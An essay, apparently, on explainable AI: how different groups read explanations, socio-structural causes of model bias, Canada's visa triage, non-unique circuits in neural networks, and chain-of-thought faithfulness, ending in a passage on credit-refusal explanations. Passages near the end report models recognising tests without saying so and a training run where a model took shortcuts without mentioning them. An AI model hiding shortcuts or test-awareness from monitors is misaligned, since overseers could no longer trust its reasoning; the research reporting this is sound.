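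*Explainable AI Reloaded* (2024) recommends social transparency for large language models too. One attraction is that an organisation can keep such records for any system that makes recommendations, even if nobody can interpret the model. But managers can also use the records to watch their staff, as the cybersecurity analyst warned. Social transparency also takes work. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) describes explaining as a job for a team, which needs time to do it and someone to pass the explanation on to the people affected.

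### The same explanations, read by two groups

In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) tested whether people with different training read the same explanations differently. They compared 96 students taking an AI course at an American university with 83 people from an online crowdwork site who had no knowledge of programming or AI. The groups were similar in age and level of education.

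Participants imagined being stranded on another planet and depending on robots to fetch food across a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. They watched videos of three robots succeeding and failing. The same program had produced the moves of all three, so the robots moved identically and differed only in their explanations. One gave reasons in ordinary English, another announced each move without a reason, as in "I will move right", and the third displayed a row of unlabelled numbers.

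The numbers were Q-values, the program's estimates of how good each available move was. The program chose the move with the highest Q-value. Participants did not know this. They ranked the robots on how understandable, intelligent and friendly each seemed, how confident they were that it could do its task, and how willing they would be to give it a second chance.

Both groups liked the reason-giving robot best overall. Across both groups, its odds of a higher rank were 5.5 times those of the announcing robot, whose odds were 2.66 times those of the numbers robot. The groups differed on the other two robots. People without an AI background had about twice the students' odds of ranking the announcing robot higher, while the students had about twice the other group's odds of ranking the numbers robot higher.

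The students found the numbers robot harder to understand than the announcing robot but judged it more intelligent. Many assumed that the numbers came from an algorithm and would be useful for debugging, even if they could not say what the numbers meant. People without an AI background preferred the announcing robot on every quality except intelligence. Some took their own confusion as a sign that the numbers robot (NR) was more intelligent. One wrote, "Because I could not understand [NR's] output, I deemed it to be intelligent."

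Ehsan and colleagues conclude that both groups had "unwarranted faith in numbers". This finding about people depends on a fact about the program, which the researchers had to know before they could call the faith unwarranted. Q-values show which move the program rates highest, but they cannot show how it came to rate that move above another. If they could, the students' hopes of using them for debugging would have been reasonable.

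The popularity of the reason-giving robot is more troubling than the researchers suggest. A separate language program wrote its sentences, and that program was designed to produce plausible reasons a person might give after making the same moves. The numbers, by contrast, were the quantities that determined each move. People therefore preferred the explanation with the weakest guarantee of faithfulness to the one with the strongest. This is a good reason not to decide by vote which explanation is correct, though it doesn't justify showing the public unlabelled numbers.

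The study is limited as evidence about real use because participants only watched and ranked, and never had to act on an explanation. The two groups also differed in more than their knowledge of AI, since one was a university class and the other was working for pay online. Still, the comments are strong evidence that an explanation doesn't have the same meaning for everyone who sees it. Professional training is one source of such differences, and culture may be another.

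### Whose standards a method meets

If readers differ this much, it matters who decides what counts as a good explanation. Hancox-Li and Kumar (2021), in *Epistemic values in feature importance methods*, approach this question through feminist epistemology, a branch of philosophy that studies how people's social position affects what they know and whose knowledge others accept. Its central idea here is that knowledge is situated, meaning that people always know things from a particular position, never from a neutral "view from nowhere".

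Hancox-Li and Kumar complain that papers on feature attribution often call a mathematical property "desirable" without specifying for whom or for what purpose. Their main example is the Shapley value and Lundberg and Lee's proof of its uniqueness. They point out that even in game theory, mathematicians described some of the formula's assumptions as "mathematically convenient" and "not so innocent". They also cite two studies of SHAP's users. One found that SHAP's explanations matched people's intuitions, and the other found that SHAP did little to help data scientists notice obvious problems in their data.

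Hancox-Li and Kumar trace the usual meaning of "importance" to Leo Breiman, an influential statistician. Statisticians had often ranked variables in order to discard the unimportant ones and get a simpler model, which they hoped would describe a real process. Breiman cared more about accurate prediction, and proposed that a variable is important if deleting it seriously damages a model's predictions. The statisticians Brad Efron and Bruce Hoadley objected at the time, but Breiman's idea spread, partly because versions of it took little computation and worked for any kind of model. In Ehsan and Riedl's terms this was a closure, and Hancox-Li and Kumar think the debate could have gone another way. They worry that universal benchmarks would produce another closure, steering new methods towards the needs of whichever groups had designed the tests.

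Lundberg and Lee's theorem is still true for everyone, and Hancox-Li and Kumar don't suggest otherwise. They reject complete relativism and allow that some views are "less false" than others. They object to concluding that everyone should use this attribution because it is the only one with these properties, and they are right that the theorem does not support that conclusion.

A bolder claim from feminist epistemology is that people with the least power can have an advantage in describing the world accurately. For explanations of models, this seems right about some subjects and wrong about others. A refused applicant probably knows better than the lender what it is like to go without the loan, but has no special insight into how much weight the model gives to savings.

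### Causes outside the model

In *Beyond Model Interpretability*, Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024) argue that a complete account of a model can still leave out the most important reason for its outputs. They propose "socio-structural explanations", which describe how institutions, laws, customs and the distribution of resources contribute to what a model does.

They introduce the idea with an example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel. A teacher decides in advance to give a class one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs, and Mary gets the A. "She wrote an original and thoughtful final" is true but a poor explanation, because if ten other students had also written excellent papers, at least nine of them would still have got a lower grade. Mary got the A because she wrote the best paper in a class where the teacher had allowed only one A.

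Smart and Kasirzadeh then imagine a model that recommends executives and deducts 0.1 points a year for long career gaps. In their example, 40% of the women have gaps, averaging 2.5 years, compared with 10% of the men, whose gaps average one year. If the deduction applies to each year of a gap, the average losses are

$$\text{women: }0.4\times2.5\times0.1=0.10\qquad\text{men: }0.1\times1\times0.1=0.01$$

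An attribution method could report every candidate's deduction correctly, and a rejected woman would learn that her career gap lowered her score by 0.25 points. She would not learn that women as a group lose ten times as much as men, or that in the example this happens because women do more of the childcare.

Smart and Kasirzadeh work through the real case of an algorithm that hospitals in the United States used to decide which patients should get extra care. It was supposed to estimate patients' need for care, but it predicted their cost. Obermeyer and colleagues, whose study Smart and Kasirzadeh draw on, found that care for Black patients cost $1,800 a year less on average than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The algorithm therefore gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to qualify for help.

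Suppose a Black patient asks why the score was low. "Your past medical costs were low" could be a faithful answer, but the patient might conclude from it that they were healthy. The socio-structural explanation includes two more facts: Black patients' costs were low because they had less access to care, and the designers had treated low cost as low need.

The explanation covers more than the model, but its claims can still be true or false. Obermeyer and colleagues verified an important part of it by comparing the health of Black and white patients who had the same score. Nobody could verify the explanation by changing one input and rerunning the algorithm. "Decades of systemic exclusion", which Smart and Kasirzadeh offer as an explanation of the hiring model's bias, is harder to verify because it covers many possible causes without specifying how much each contributed. They acknowledge that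 such explanations require sociological expertise and are not useful in every case.

The social view adds to pragmatism a reason to worry about who gets to ask the questions. An engineer at the company that built the algorithm might ask whether its scores predicted costs accurately, find that they did, and stop. The question that exposed the problem was why Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score, and a person has to care about Black patients to think of asking it.

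### Canada's visa triage

*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed comparison of an institution's account with the experience of the people it decides about. It examines a system that Canada's immigration department uses to sort applications for temporary resident visas from people abroad. The study compares two official documents, an impact assessment by the department and a peer review by the National Research Council, with what applicants wrote on Reddit.

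According to the assessment, the system sorts applications by complexity and can automatically find routine applicants eligible. A human officer makes every refusal and every final decision, without seeing the rules that sorted the application or the system's analysis of it. The assessment has 65 questions about risk, only nine of which call for a written explanation, and 41 about measures to reduce risk. The department's answers put the system at level 2 of 4, a "moderate" impact. The department rated the effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact".

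The model is a decision tree, a type of model that people can read. The peer reviewers looked at how it was built, praised its transparency and called the overall approach "excellent, simple and clear". They also suggested trying more complex models, such as neural networks, but the department kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain, as Rudin would recommend.

The applicants could not read the tree. The assessment gives little detail about which facts the system uses or how it defines complexity, and many of the supporting documents are not public. The model was interpretable to the reviewers but a black box to the applicants, like the lender's secret rule.

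Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts, dated from June 2021 to September 2025, from five Reddit communities about immigration to Canada. A program grouped the posts into 42 clusters by topic. Only three clusters, containing about 5% of the posts, or roughly 160, were specifically about temporary resident visas. The researchers read these posts closely for recurring themes and compared them with the official documents.

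One cluster of threads was about refusals. A user described a friend who needed a visa to change planes in Canada during a layover of about four hours. The friend had reported having C$1,500 for the stop, and the officer's refusal letter cited insufficient assets. The user asked, "Is this not enough?" Others in such threads offered advice based on their own cases, such as proving that one owns property or getting a letter from an employer. Together they were trying to work out the rule from the decisions people had received.

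Another cluster was about waiting. In one thread, a user reported that the official processing time had risen from around 210 days to more than 390, and another had just received an answer after 270. A pregnant woman wanted her parents with her for the birth in November and feared that a second refusal would hurt their chances later. The remaining cluster was about when and how to apply. An Afghan living in Kuwait asked whether to apply alone or with the family, and how much money to show in the bank. Someone else wondered whether an existing US visa would speed up the process.

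Das and colleagues describe three asymmetries between the official account and the applicants' experience:

| Asymmetry | In the official documents | In the applicants' posts |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic (who can know the rule) | The model is transparent and well documented | People guess at the criteria from one another's results |
| Jurisdictional (where the applicant stands) | One procedure applies to everyone | People suspect that nationality, past visas and place of application matter |
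| Temporal-relational (what waiting does) | The impact is moderate and reversible | Delay disrupts births, weddings, jobs and studies |

The evidence for these is uneven. It is good for the epistemic asymmetry, since the documents show that reviewers had information about the model that applicants lacked, and the posts show applicants trying to make up for that lack. The posts are also good evidence that delay can cause harm that the assessment's rating doesn't capture. They cannot show how common that harm is, because Reddit users are not a representative sample of applicants, and Das and colleagues do not treat them as one.

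The Reddit posts on jurisdictional asymmetry show that applicants *believe* nationality affects their treatment. They may be right, and the assessment gives them little reason to think otherwise, because it describes tests for gender bias but includes little about nationality or wealth. Whether the decision tree sorts two otherwise identical applicants differently because of their passports is a question about the tree, which the department could answer quickly but the posts can't answer, however many there are.

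The study also shows the risk of explaining the wrong thing. If the assessment is accurate, the decision tree refuses nobody, so it did not refuse the traveller with C$1,500. A flawless explanation of the tree might have shown why the application went to an officer for closer examination, but not why the officer thought the money insufficient. Explaining that refusal requires looking at the tree, the officer and the regulations together, which is the main recommendation of the sociotechnical view.

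Das and colleagues add that the secrecy harms some applicants more than others. People with ordinary cases can find many similar cases online, while those with unusual cases find little useful advice. Having to guess the criteria may also tempt some applicants to misrepresent themselves, which requires more checking and lengthens the wait for everyone.

### Disputes about facts, relevance and authority

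Different groups' competing interpretations do not show that there is no truth about why a model produced an output. Cyclists who disagreed about whether the high-wheeled bicycle was a good machine could still agree on the diameter of its wheel. In the same way, an auditor and an applicant can mean different things by "explainable" and still agree that the score would have been 0.62 with savings of 0.9. Ehsan and Riedl argue against a single definition of explainability, which is a much weaker claim than that statements about models are neither true nor false.

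In *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, Sarkar (2022) argues that no explanation is neutral, because people always give one with some outcome in mind. In Sarkar's view, mathematical definitions of explanation aren't neutral either, because choosing one is a political act. Sarkar grants that a mathematically defined explanation is the same for every observer, but considers this a weak kind of objectivity. By that standard, a spoken explanation would also be objective, because its words are the same for everyone who hears them.

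The point about choice is correct. People decide whose problem a method will address before it calculates anything, and the hospital algorithm shows how much can depend on that decision. Someone chose to predict cost, so anyone who then explained the scores in terms of cost was working on the hospital's budget problem, not on the problem of patients who were sick and not getting care. Checking the explanation for errors would not have revealed this.

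The comparison with spoken words is less convincing. Words that sound the same to everybody may still be false, but people with opposing interests can test a statement about how a model responds to a changed input. This is especially valuable to the weaker party. Obermeyer and colleagues could show that the hospital algorithm disadvantaged Black patients because that was a fact about the algorithm, whatever its makers would have preferred.

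It therefore helps to ask whether each dispute is about a fact, a fact's relevance, or someone's authority to decide. The studies include disputes of all three kinds.

| Dispute | What it is about | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Do the robot's numbers reveal why it values one move above another? | Fact | Knowing how the program calculates them |
| Does nationality affect how Canada's system sorts an application? | Fact | Testing the decision tree |
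| Does a salesperson need to hear about colleagues' sales? | Relevance | Knowing what the salesperson has to decide |
| Should an explanation of a hospital score mention unequal access to care? | Relevance | Knowing what the patient or auditor wants to find out |
| May a salesperson go below the recommended price? | Authority | The company's rules |
| Is C$1,500 enough for a four-hour layover? | Authority | An officer applying the regulations, or someone who can overrule the officer |

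Some disputes belong in more than one row. How long applicants wait is a question of fact, and whether a missed birth should count as an impact of the system is a question of relevance. The rating on the form is a question of authority, because the department fills in the form about itself. Publishing the decision tree would tell applicants a good deal about how the department sorts them, but it would settle none of these questions. Applicants would still need someone outside the department with the power to change the rating.

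Better explanations also help least with disputes about authority. The traveller with C$1,500 could learn the exact sum the officer had in mind and still have no way to argue that four hours in an airport should not require it. Doing so requires contestability, the practical ability to challenge a decision and have someone reconsider it. An explanation can better inform a challenge, but the duty to hear it has to come from law or the institution's own rules.

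## Whether a model's internals or its own words give a single answer

A dispute about what a model computed should be easier to settle for someone who can look inside the model. Canada's immigration department could find out whether nationality matters by reading its decision tree, because the tree's steps determine how applications are sorted. Engineers who run a neural network can also see every number in it. If explanations conflict only because most methods work from outside the model, the conflict should disappear once researchers examine the model's parts or the model writes out its own reasoning.

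### How researchers find a circuit

Researchers who look for circuits assume that a small part of a network accounts for most of any one behaviour, and that a simple algorithm describes what that part does. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, therefore divide an explanation into a "what", the algorithm, and a "where", its location in the network.

Some researchers look for the location first. They remove one part of the network, or replace its value as in activation patching, and keep the part in the circuit if the output changes. Then they run the circuit as a small network of its own and count how often it disagrees with the full one. If *S(x)* is the circuit's answer to an input *x* and *g(x)* is the full network's, the error over a set of inputs *X* is

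$$\text{circuit error}=1-\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\mathbb{1}[S(x)=g(x)]$$

The term after the summation sign is 1 when the two answers match and 0 when they don't, so a perfect circuit has an error of zero. The researchers then try to work out what each neuron in the circuit does.

Others start with a guess about the algorithm and search the network for the algorithm's intermediate steps. Suppose one of these steps checks for high debt. The researchers run the network on one applicant, but replace the values of the neurons they think perform this step with the values those neurons had for a different applicant. They make the same swap in the algorithm. The guess passes if the network and the algorithm give the same output after every such swap.

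An explanation would be unique if only one location and one algorithm passed these tests.

### Thousands of explanations for a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues looked for rival explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network that computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network can compute XOR in more than one natural way. Method A checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, and returns 1 if only the first check succeeds. Method B checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and returns 1 if either check succeeds.

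| Inputs | A: either? | A: both? | B: only the first? | B: only the second? | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The outputs always match, but the intermediate values differ whenever both inputs are 1, so looking inside ought to tell the two methods apart.

Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR without error in a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. For each circuit, they listed the logical steps its neurons could stand for, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations, or about 45,500 in all. They also worked in the other direction, starting from candidate algorithms and testing where each could be placed in the network. They tried only two algorithms, and both passed perfectly, in a total of 159 different placements.

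Part of this freedom arises because someone has to decide which of a neuron's values count as 1. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs, each 0 or 1, so its value is 0, 1 or 2. If values above 0.5 count as 1, the neuron computes whether at least one input is 1, but if only values above 1.5 count, it computes whether both are.

As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. These figures leave out networks in which the search found nothing. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the numbers, but only up to about four functions.

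The totals probably exaggerate how many different mechanisms there are, because the search counts two circuits separately even if they differ by a single connection. But methods A and B differ by more than that, and choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one candidate. The tests Méloux and colleagues used can show that a circuit is able to do the job alone, which does not establish that the full network relies on it. They suggest a stricter test, which would require an explanation to account for every state of the network and to justify leaving any part out.

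Méloux and colleagues could not search a large network exhaustively, but they trained a bigger one to tell handwritten zeros from ones, searched its last few layers, and found 3,209 valid circuits. They accept that large language models are very different from these networks, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why it would.

### The same model, analysed 15,840 ways

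Companies might one day use circuits in the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) examined a real language model, GPT-2 small, to ask whether two competent analysts would file compatible statements if they studied the same model with the same software but chose different settings.

The behaviour to explain was completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", a standard task in this research. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which move information between words, and 12 blocks of neurons. Mahale's software counts 32,491 connections among the model's parts.

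An analyst has to decide, among other things, how to remove a part, how to measure the effect, and how large an effect is enough to keep the part. Mahale varied seven such choices, using only options from published software, and fixed the plan of 18,480 combinations in advance. One of the seven search methods crashed every time, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of those, no circuit met the threshold, so 7,561 analyses produced a result. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of its size and whether most of it lay in the early, middle or late layers.

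Mahale measured disagreement by the flip rate, the share of pairs of analyses that lead to different statements. If *N* is the number of analyses and *n*<sub>c</sub> is the number that lead to statement *c*, the flip rate is

$$F=1-\frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

If three of four analyses point to early layers and one points to late layers, three of the six possible pairs disagree, so the rate is 50%. For GPT-2 it was 73.2%. The most common conclusion, reached in 41.1% of the analyses, was that the behaviour depended on a large circuit mainly in the early layers. The next most common, reached in 28.5%, was that it depended on a small circuit mainly in the late layers.

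Mahale proposes a rule for when such evidence is good enough to file. If π* is the share of analyses that support the most common statement, and α is the amount of disagreement a regulator will tolerate, the evidence is "filable" when

$$\pi^*\ge 1-\alpha$$

Even a regulator who tolerated 20% disagreement would need a share of 80%, far above 41.1%. Mahale also wrote simpler statements, for people affected by a decision, that named the part of the input that mattered. The simplest version had only two possible answers, and the more common one still reached only 72.9%.

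Much of the disagreement came from the size of the circuits. To see how much, Mahale compared them with random sets of connections of the same sizes:

| Comparison | Flip rate, discovered circuits | Flip rate, random circuits |
|---|---|---|
| All sizes together | 73.2% | 67.7% |
| Only circuits of equal size | 27.5% | 42.3% |
| Equal size, statement names only the layers | 27.1% | 38.2% |

Among circuits of equal size, the discovered ones were more consistent than chance, although more than a quarter of pairs still disagreed about where in the model the behaviour came from. The discovered circuits look worse than random ones in the first row because a random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches every part of the model and so always produces the same statement. If every analyst had used the same measure of the effect, the most influential of the seven choices, the overall rate would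 have fallen only to 59.4%.

The random circuits also show a weakness in the filing rule. Every discovered circuit with 5,000 or 10,000 connections led to the same statement, which would pass the rule at any tolerance, but every random circuit of those sizes led to that statement too. Analysts may agree only because their test has one possible result.

Circuits with different connections may do the same job. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found this when the inputs varied but the task stayed the same. Mahale's circuits, by contrast, gave the same verdict on only 60.3% of examples, hardly more than their accuracy alone would produce, so they were not interchangeable. But the smallest circuits were right on only about 51% of examples, and a third of the 7,561 analyses produced circuits of ten connections. Such circuits don't reproduce the behaviour they are supposed to explain. The largest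 circuits were right on about 95% of examples and agreed on 92%.

Some of the 73.2% is therefore disagreement among bad explanations, whereas the circuits that Méloux and colleagues counted were all perfect by the usual test. Mahale's result is a strong reason not to file a circuit based on a single analysis, at least for this model and task. It is weaker evidence that GPT-2 has no single mechanism for finding "Mary".

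### How many neurons an answer needs

Researchers often demonstrate a circuit by disabling a group of neurons and showing that the answer changes. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) gives an example from work at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of models. The language model Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". When the researchers removed 18 neurons connected with the film, it answered "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" fell to 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left that probability at 0.91.

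The experiment shows that the group matters, but not whether all 18 neurons were necessary or whether other neurons could have had the same effect. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) examines both questions in three smaller language models, using groups of 12 neurons. A group of 12 has 2<sup>12</sup> = 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all.

Yavuz used questions that take two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*?" The model has to get from the film to Simba and from Simba to Scar. While the model processed the last piece of this question, Yavuz overwrote 12 selected neurons with the values they had for a simpler question, "Who is the main character of *The Lion King*?" The model's preferred answer changed from Scar to Simba. This procedure changed the preferred answer in 28 of 32 tests across the three models,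 while overwriting 12 random neurons never did.

The full group was rarely necessary. The smallest subset that changed the answer had between one and eight neurons, depending on the question and the model. In 17 of the 28 successful tests, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer.

Whether such alternatives exist seems to depend on how strongly the model favours its original answer. Yavuz measured this by the margin, which is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the intermediate one. Suppose overwriting any one of four neurons lowers the margin by 2, and the effects add up, as they roughly did in these models. If the margin is 3, overwriting any two neurons is enough to change the answer, so the four neurons can be split into two separate pairs that each work. If the margin is 5, it takes three neurons, and any two sets of three must overlap.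 The same four neurons then look like a redundant group on one question and a more tightly connected group on another.

Yavuz's results fit this pattern. Separate alternatives existed in 13 of 15 tests with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of 13 with a higher margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the data, so the pattern needs confirming. The models were also small, and the search covered only the 12 selected neurons, so more alternatives may exist elsewhere in the network. For the separate subsets, Yavuz relied on the scores and did not check what the model would write.

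An earlier experiment in the same work shows how easily a group of neurons can seem more meaningful than it is. Yavuz asked a model which of two cities was a country's capital, and found that setting 12 neurons to zero reduced its margin by 27%. Doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. But when Yavuz gave the 12 neurons their values from other capital questions, the margin hardly changed, because those values were nearly the same for every question. The model needed the neurons to be active, but there was no sign that they carried information about Paris in particular. As with feature attributions, the result depended on what the researcher used as a replacement.

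Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point out that many methods, including causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random parameters. The title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to human emotions in a dead fish. Méloux and colleagues recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against specific alternatives. The choice of alternative matters, as with Yavuz's capital questions, where the 12 neurons passed a comparison with random neurons but failed one with other questions.

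### Redundancy as a fact about the model

A realist can reply that two groups of neurons can each be enough for an answer without contradiction, just as a lender can have two grounds for refusing a loan. When the applicant had both a low income and high debt, there was still a truth about the lender's rule, which was that either condition was sufficient for refusal. Networks can also have backups. Yavuz cites work on the "Mary and John" task that found backup attention heads, which take over when researchers disable the main ones, and other work in which later layers compensated for missing earlier ones. An explanation that reports both the main part and its backup is better than one that reports only one of them.

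This seems right about Yavuz's results. Once someone has chosen the 12 neurons, the replacement values and what counts as a changed answer, each of the 4,096 subsets either changes the answer or doesn't. Anyone who repeats the experiment with the same choices should get the same table of results, apart from small numerical errors, so the table is a ground truth for a narrow question.

The table soon becomes too large to use, though, because each extra neuron doubles the number of measurements. A group of 18 neurons would need 262,144, and nobody could make or read such a table for a whole language model. People have to select from it according to their purpose. An engineer who wants to stop a model from giving a certain answer needs to know every group that can produce it, while someone who doubts that a particular group has any effect needs only one experiment.

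The reply is less convincing for the XOR network. "Either group is enough" is one consistent statement, but methods A and B are different sequences of steps. A realist could say that both are simplified descriptions and only the network's numbers are the truth. The ground truth would then be the list of parameters, which people could already see but could not understand. Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to classical mechanics, where two formulations assume different underlying things but predict the same motions. They add that a pragmatist may not mind, as long as each explanation lets people predict and control the network.

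### Whether each neuron has one job

Some of the ambiguity comes from deciding what the parts of a network are. Early studies found neurons that responded to unrelated things, including one in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by overlapping the representations, which is called superposition. They therefore trained a second model, often a sparse autoencoder, to translate the network's activity into cleaner features, and looked for circuits among those features. The resulting circuits depend on the second model as well as the network.

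Cammarata thinks modern networks are clean enough to study directly, and estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. About 7% more have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A neuron that seems to mix several jobs often has one job that has broadened. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

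The estimate is preliminary. Cammarata acknowledges that it depends on how weak a response must be to be ignored, and on what counts as a single thing. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and people could reasonably count these as one thing or several.

Other evidence supports this. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as the features from sparse autoencoders do, so the second model may not be necessary for finding circuits. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's more technical study of a single model, found that most neurons had either one function or one that mattered far more than the rest, though some had unrelated functions. Short written descriptions of the neurons predicted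 with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a given passage rather than to random text.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One neuron responds to two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but helps the model produce the word "John" for both, so whether it has one job or two depends on whether it is judged by its output or its inputs.

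Even if each neuron is easy to understand, there may be too many of them to follow. Tigges and colleagues had found that they could switch off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activity in their model while increasing its prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Goodfire, applied the same limit on error to 23 models. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number needed for each token (a word or piece of a word) rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. This doesn't contradict the 90% estimate, which inneratom-ai has yet to test, but nobody could take in an explanation with 286,000 parts.

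If Cammarata is right, researchers would have a more natural set of parts for building circuits. They would still have to choose between circuits, since Yavuz's groups were made of individual neurons and often had alternatives. Shone and Dunlap similarly found that making a model get a fact wrong usually means changing many neurons, although those neurons mostly represent things related to the fact.

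### From complete accounts to practical tools

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at a full understanding of how neural networks work. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey explained that the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting unwanted behaviour and finding its cause. Smith and colleagues had described a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. These decisions about how to spend researchers' time don't prove that a complete account is impossible, but they suggest that the people with the best access to leading models don't expect one soon.

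A newer tool translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe a set of internal values in words and another copy to reconstruct the values from the description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. When Anthropic used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release, some descriptions indicated that the model was treating a situation as a test, even though nothing it had written said so.

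The training does not directly reward a description for being faithful. The second copy might be able to use wording that would mislead a human reader, so a good reconstruction does not prove that the description is true in its ordinary sense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with independent methods. Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools that turn internal activity into text, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

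### What a model writes about its reasoning

A language model that writes out its reasoning on the way to a decision gives a single account of that decision, but the account is itself an output of the model and may leave out something that influenced the decision. Researchers usually have no complete list of these influences to check the account against.

Researchers can get around this for one narrow question, whether a hint affected a model's answer, by planting the hint themselves. They ask the model a multiple-choice question many times, then repeat this with an added line suggesting that the answer is C. If the model now chooses C much more often, the hint made a difference, whatever the model writes. They then check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. The trigger word that Lee and colleagues trained into a language model served the same purpose.

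Suppose the model chooses C in 10 of 100 attempts without the hint and in 70 of 100 with it. The hint must account for about 60 of those 70 answers. If the reasoning mentions the hint in only 20 of them, we can conclude, without knowing how the model works, that in about 40 cases the hint changed the answer but the reasoning didn't mention it.

The test shows only whether the reasoning reported one influence that the researchers planted. A model could mention the hint every time and still give a false account of how it chose between A and B when there was no hint. A mention also doesn't prove that the hint affected that particular answer, since the model might have chosen C anyway. Like the tests of saliency maps, this test is better at exposing unfaithful explanations than at confirming faithful ones.

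*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* found in 2025 that omissions also occur when nobody has planted anything. The unmentioned tests in Claude Opus 4.6 are a 2026 example. Newer models may also write down less of what they do. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

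Training can make written reasoning less informative. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run that penalized a model for taking shortcuts. By mistake, the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

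Anyone who counted only the shortcuts mentioned in the written reasoning would have overestimated how much the model had improved. To notice the change, someone had to detect shortcuts from what the model did and compare them with what it wrote. The figures come from one training run and aren't evidence that the model was trying to hide anything, since the penalty would have favoured reasoning without such mentions whether or not it was. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

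The same comparison is possible for a single decision. Suppose a lender's language model writes that it refused an applicant because of low savings. The lender can raise the savings in the file, change nothing else and run the model several more times. If it now approves the applicant, savings made a difference. If it keeps refusing, the written reason may be false, or another problem may be enough for a refusal by itself.

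## What explanation is owed to a person refused credit

Nothing in a model determines whether to compare a refused applicant with the average applicant or with someone who barely qualified. A legislature or a court could choose one comparison for everyone. A refusal would then have one legally correct explanation, even if several were mathematically correct. Credit is a good test of whether institutions can make this choice, because US lenders have had to give reasons for refusals since the 1970s and the European Union's highest court ruled on the subject in 2025.

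### A phone contract for €10 a month

The European ruling is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union. A mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified as CK, relying on an automated assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) that she was not creditworthy enough.

CK asked for an explanation under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). When a company makes a significant decision about someone solely by automated means, Article 15 entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court had ruled that calculating a score can itself be such a decision if another company relies heavily on it.

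D&B told CK that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data about her, and argued that trade secrecy protected the rest. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that D&B had already complied, so CK went to court again. The Vienna court then noticed that the score D&B had sent her indicated very good credit, although she had been refused because she was assessed as unable to pay even €10 a month. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of that score would not have explained the refusal.

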